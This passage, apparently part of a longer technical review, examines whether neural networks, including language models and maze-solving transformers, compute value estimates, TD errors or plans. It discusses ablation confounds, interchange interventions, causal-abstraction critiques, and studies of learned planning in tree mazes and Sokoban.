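The fourth column is for coordinates chosen by the size of the network's own weights. Wanda is a method for deciding which parts of a network to prune. The small gain from random ablation in layer 2 is within the margin of error, since each score has a standard error of about two points.

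As another control, Xu and colleagues trained a similar probe to predict the next token and zeroed the coordinates it relied on most. Accuracy did not fall in any of the four layers, even though the model predicts the next token at every step. A probe's reliance on a coordinate is therefore a poor guide to whether the network needs it, and the value neurons may be important for reasons other than their usefulness to the value probe.

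One possible reason is that some coordinates of the residual stream have unusually large activity, and removing them can disrupt a network in general. Xu and colleagues tested several known kinds of influential coordinates and weights in layer 2. Removing "rogue dimensions" did the most harm, lowering accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% when value neurons were removed. They still list overlap with high-activity coordinates as an unresolved confound. They also don't know whether probes trained on different sets of solutions would select the same neurons, and they describe the interventions as preliminary insights, not conclusive causal evidence.

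They inferred from a comparison between tasks that the neurons might be specific to reward. Ablating value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K (school math problems) and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC (science questions). On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 points on the other.

But answers to factual questions are usually much shorter than worked solutions. Suppose an ablation gives each token a 0.2% chance of containing a fatal mistake. A 5-token answer would then avoid such mistakes 99% of the time, but a 300-token solution only 55% of the time. General damage could therefore produce the same pattern. A fairer comparison would use tasks that require long outputs but little reasoning, such as copying or translating a page.

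The link to TD errors is more indirect. Xu and colleagues zeroed 20% of the coordinates in earlier layers of a larger Qwen model and measured the activity of one of their "dopamine neurons" in layer 5. Zeroing the top value neurons moved the dopamine neuron's peaks and troughs, while zeroing random coordinates hardly affected them. This suggests that the supposed error depends on the supposed values, as a TD error should, but the evidence is one neuron's response to a very large intervention. They did not report ablating the dopamine neurons themselves, so there is no evidence yet that the model needs them.

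### Interventions that could identify an error signal

An ablation can show that a network needs a feature for a task, but not that the feature is a TD error. A TD error changes the stored value of the state the learner has just left, in proportion to the error. Llama would perform worse without a latent that marked the current state, recorded the latest reward or predicted the next word, and none of these is an error that drives learning.

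The small environment from the beginning shows what to look for instead. State S leads to A, which leads to B with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3. B is worth 10, C is worth 0, and the discount is 1. If a researcher adds 4 to the supposed error after one move from A to B, and the learning rate is 0.1, the later value of A should be 0.4 higher than without the intervention. Adding 8 should raise it by 0.8, and subtracting 4 should lower it by 0.4. The values of B and C should stay the same, as should the value of S until the learner next moves from S to A. The change in A's value should shrink by a tenth of its current size each time the learner leaves A again, because later errors correct it.

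The table compares this test with two others. The model-free learner stores values and updates them with TD errors, and the model-based learner estimates transitions and computes values from them.

| Intervention | Learner with stored values and TD updates | Learner that computes values from transitions | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the supposed error at one step | Only the value of the preceding state changes at first, in proportion and with the right sign | No change if the network merely computes the error without using it | Changing the feature may also change the network's record of the event |
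| Change A's transition probabilities to 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C | Values stay the same, even if a probe now reads the new probabilities | The values of A and S both fall from 7 to 3 | The network may have other copies of the transitions |
| Block later tokens from attending to one move from A to B | Little change once another token has stored the updated value | The move drops out of the estimate if the network counts on demand | A network that keeps running counts would also show little change |

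The first test is the most direct one for TD learning, but the researcher has to measure the later value independently of the feature they changed. In a task with choices, the probability of choosing A works well for this, since a real change in value should affect it. The timing of the effect depends on the architecture. In the TD transformer that Wang, Blaser and colleagues built by hand, each layer performs one update, so a change in one layer should affect only the preceding state in the next layer, and later layers will then pass it further back.

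The second test follows the definition of model-based learning more closely, because it checks whether values depend on transitions. A network that counts on demand has no single row to edit, so the researcher may have to change the stored pairs of neighbouring states at many earlier positions. Changing the prompt would be easier but much less informative, because every kind of learner would then receive different experience.

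The third test can separate stored estimates from estimates that the network recomputes from the record. Suppose seven of ten earlier departures from A led to B, and the researcher hides one of the seven. A network that recounts the departures each time will estimate the probability of reaching B as 6/9 instead of 7/10, and the value of A will fall from 7 to 6.67. But the researcher can't tell from this test alone whether a stored estimate came from TD errors or from counting.

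### Swapping activity between two runs

Setting activity to an arbitrary value can put a network in a state it never otherwise enters. An interchange intervention avoids part of this problem by using activity from another run. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher proposes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables a location in the network. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activity at one location from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

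For example, suppose both runs end with the same move from A to B, where B is worth 10. In the first run, earlier events have given A a value of 5, so the TD error is +5. In the second, A has a value of 9, so the error is +1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no swap, A ends the first run with a value of 5.5. The researcher copies the supposed error from the second run into the first.

| What the copied activity contains | Later value of A in the first run |
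|---|---|
| Only the TD error | 5.1 |
| Only the fact that A led to B | 5.5, as before |
| The whole updated value of A | 9.1 |

This swap is a much better test than an ablation because the three explanations predict different numbers. Researchers usually summarise the results of many such swaps as interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

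The method's weak point is the search for locations. A variable may be spread over many numbers, so researchers often train an alignment map, a function that converts the activity into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. It also reports 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. In such cases the map itself computes the algorithm's variables, much as a flexible probe can learn T itself.

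Linear maps limit this freedom but may still leave several possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and argue that generalisation and prediction are central to judging such explanations.

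Once the successor representation (SR) has converged, a linear map converts its temporal-difference (TD) error into the error of a learner that predicts the next state, so a search for one error could easily find the other. Researchers therefore have to choose swaps that should affect the two learners differently. After a swapped error for a move from A, an SR learner should change only its row for A at first. A learner that corrects its transition estimates and computes the SR from them should also change the rows of every state that leads to A. The alignment map should then make correct predictions on new graphs without retraining, and fail on a network with random weights. Passing these tests would not rule out untested alternatives, but it would be far more informative than high accuracy on the swaps used to fit the map.

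### Tracing decisions in maze-solving transformers

Another approach is to start at the decision and trace which parts of the input the network used. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan did this with small three-layer transformers, which they trained from scratch to output the best action from the current state, given a record of another agent's exploration. Each transition in the record was a single memory token containing the old state, the action, the new state and the reward. A query token at the end contained the current state.

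One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. The other used mazes shaped like branching trees, with up to 127 states and a reward at the end of one branch. The test environments had new reward locations or layouts, and states that looked different from any in training, so the networks had to learn about them from the record. In the grid, they performed almost perfectly after the reward had appeared once in the record. They took the shortest route to the reward in over 60% of shortcut tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and sometimes passed through states that had never appeared in the record.

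Fang and Rajan first tested whether a linear probe could read the value of the current state from the query token. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, a state d moves away has value γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. In the grid, the probe predicted this value well, but it predicted γᵈ better when d was the straight-line distance to the goal. A goal three squares across and four up is seven moves away but five squares away in a straight line. With a discount factor of 0.8, γᵈ is 0.21 for the first distance and 0.33 for the second. The network can only move along the grid, so the better fit for straight-line distance suggests that it represents positions, from which the probe can compute an approximate value.

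In the tree mazes, the probe could read values reliably only within two or three moves of the reward. It did best with a discount of 0.4, but at that discount a state five moves away has a value of only 0.01, so a probe can do well by predicting zero almost everywhere. With a discount of 0.8, which would give useful values across more of the maze, it explained at most 53% of the variance. Fang and Rajan concluded that the networks did not follow a gradient of values to the reward. This is reasonable evidence against a complete table of values, though a linear probe could miss values that are encoded non-linearly.

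They then looked for planning, which on their account requires the model to retrieve the states between its current position and the goal when it decides. They measured each memory token's influence with integrated gradients, a method that moves the input gradually from a baseline to its real value and adds up the effects on the output. Tokens near the current state and near the goal had a strong influence, while those in between had little or none.

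The baseline omitted the actions from the memory tokens but kept the states and rewards. Integrated gradients assign no attribution to parts of the input that are the same in the baseline, so this analysis could detect only the influence of the recorded actions. It would not have detected a network using the intermediate transitions, without their actions, to work out which states connect to which.

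Their second test does not have this limitation. They masked the query token's attention to every memory token involving a given state, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the network's choice became. Masking intermediate states made little difference in either kind of maze. The query token therefore doesn't need to read the path step by step when the network decides, unless it can get the same information in another layer. Memory tokens could still read one another, however, and most of the computation turned out to happen between them.

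### How the networks chose their moves

In the grid, a probe could read both the current position, usually to within one square, and the direction of the goal from the query token by the second layer. Masking tokens near the current state or the goal did the most harm in that layer. Fang and Rajan propose that the network places the states on a map by joining neighbouring transitions, works out the angle to the goal and moves in that direction.

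All the grids had the same layout, so the network could store the geometry in its weights and use the record to find where each state belonged. Placing a wall between the current state and the goal would help test this. A network that only follows the angle should try to move through the wall, while one that plans over recorded transitions should go around it.

The tree mazes required a different method. In a full tree, going left or right is correct in only six states, those on the path from the root to the reward. Almost everywhere else, the correct move is back toward the root, which the network chose by default. The network therefore mainly had to recognise those six states and choose the correct branch.

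Fang and Rajan forced the query token in the last layer to attend only to memory tokens that contained the current state, and the network's choice didn't change. The original transitions in those tokens don't by themselves show which branch leads to a distant reward, so the tokens must have picked up that information in earlier layers. A probe confirmed this by decoding from each memory token whether its transition lay on the route between the root and the reward. The choice also stayed the same when the query token could attend only to tokens on this route, in either direction of travel, but it got worse when the query token could attend only to tokens off the route.

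These tags became readable in earlier layers for the transitions closest to the reward and farthest from it, and in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan think the memory tokens link transitions outward from the reward and mark the route. To choose a move, the network uses the query token to find a marked transition involving its current state and takes the move from it.

They conclude that these networks are neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense, because they use neither a gradient of values nor a search along the path at decision time. The detailed analysis covers one network per kind of maze, the best of several training runs. Some of the results also held for a six-layer version and for mazes whose states had completely unrelated appearances.

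### Planning in advance

Marking a route outward from the reward is arguably planning done in advance. Many standard planners work backward from a goal, and value iteration computes all its values before the agent has to choose. Model-based learning, as defined here, means computing values or choices from learned transitions and rewards, whether at the moment of choice or earlier. The tree network is model-based in this sense if Fang and Rajan's account of it is right.

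The original conclusion could still hold if the network stores simplified values, with a 1 for states on the route and a 0 for the rest. TD learning with replay could produce these values, since it also spreads information outward from a reward. This is a serious alternative, but the direction of the transitions counts against it. Suppose a record shows an agent walking back from a child state to its parent after finding the reward. Q-learning can use this transition to update the value of moving from the child to the parent. It can't use it to learn that the agent should move from the parent to that child, because the agent hasn't made that move.

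Fang and Rajan compared the tree network with a Q-learner that replayed the same record until it converged. The Q-learner did about as well from states that had appeared before the reward, but worse from states that had appeared only after the last reward. Some of the network's advantage probably came from its default move toward the root. But a probe could also decode the reverse of each recorded move from the memory tokens, and the network could choose the correct branch when its last layer had access only to moves away from the reward. This looks more like using knowledge of the maze's connections than repeating TD updates on recorded moves, although the tokens for those moves might have copied information from earlier moves toward the reward.

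The reverse moves are especially useful because each memory token can attend only to earlier ones. The moves that first led to the reward came before it, so they can't contain information about it. But after reaching the end of a branch, the walk has to return the way it came. Each step back can attend to the reward and to the previous steps, so the network can mark the route as the walk retraces it.

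Planning in advance has a drawback that planning at decision time avoids. If a new transition shows that the marked route has closed, the old tokens keep their marks, because they can't attend to anything that comes later. A planner that searches again for every decision would adapt immediately. The tree network might keep choosing the closed route, as a model-free learner would, even though it originally found the route by joining transitions. Someone who classifies learners by how they compute their choices would still call it model-based, while a behavioural test might classify it as model-free.

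### Learned plans in Sokoban

Research on Sokoban supports the view that planning can take unfamiliar forms inside a network. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers in these studies trained recurrent networks by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues (2019) found in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that such networks solved more levels when given extra computation before acting.

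That result is consistent with planning but doesn't show what the extra computation does. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the future actions of a network of this kind from its internal activity. They then used the probes to change that activity, which changed the network's later actions. They also found that the network sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute.

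In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed the network's plan for individual squares. For each square, the probes could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activity could make it follow a different plan. These interventions are more specific than an ablation because researchers can predict what the network will do instead, not just that it will do worse.

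A later study by Taufeeque and colleagues, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), partly explains how the plans form. Parts of the network represent possible moves for each square, and learned filters extend these moves forward and backward into paths. The paper describes these filters as a transition model. The strength of a path's activation works somewhat like a value, because it determines which of several competing paths survives.

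The Sokoban network extends paths in a similar way to how the tree network marks routes in its mazes, so it would be inconsistent to count only the Sokoban network as planning merely because the tree network stores its results in memory tokens. The tree network is even closer to model-based learning in one respect, because it has to use the record in its input to learn which states connect in a new maze. The Sokoban network can learn the game's rules during training and keep them in its weights, since they never change.
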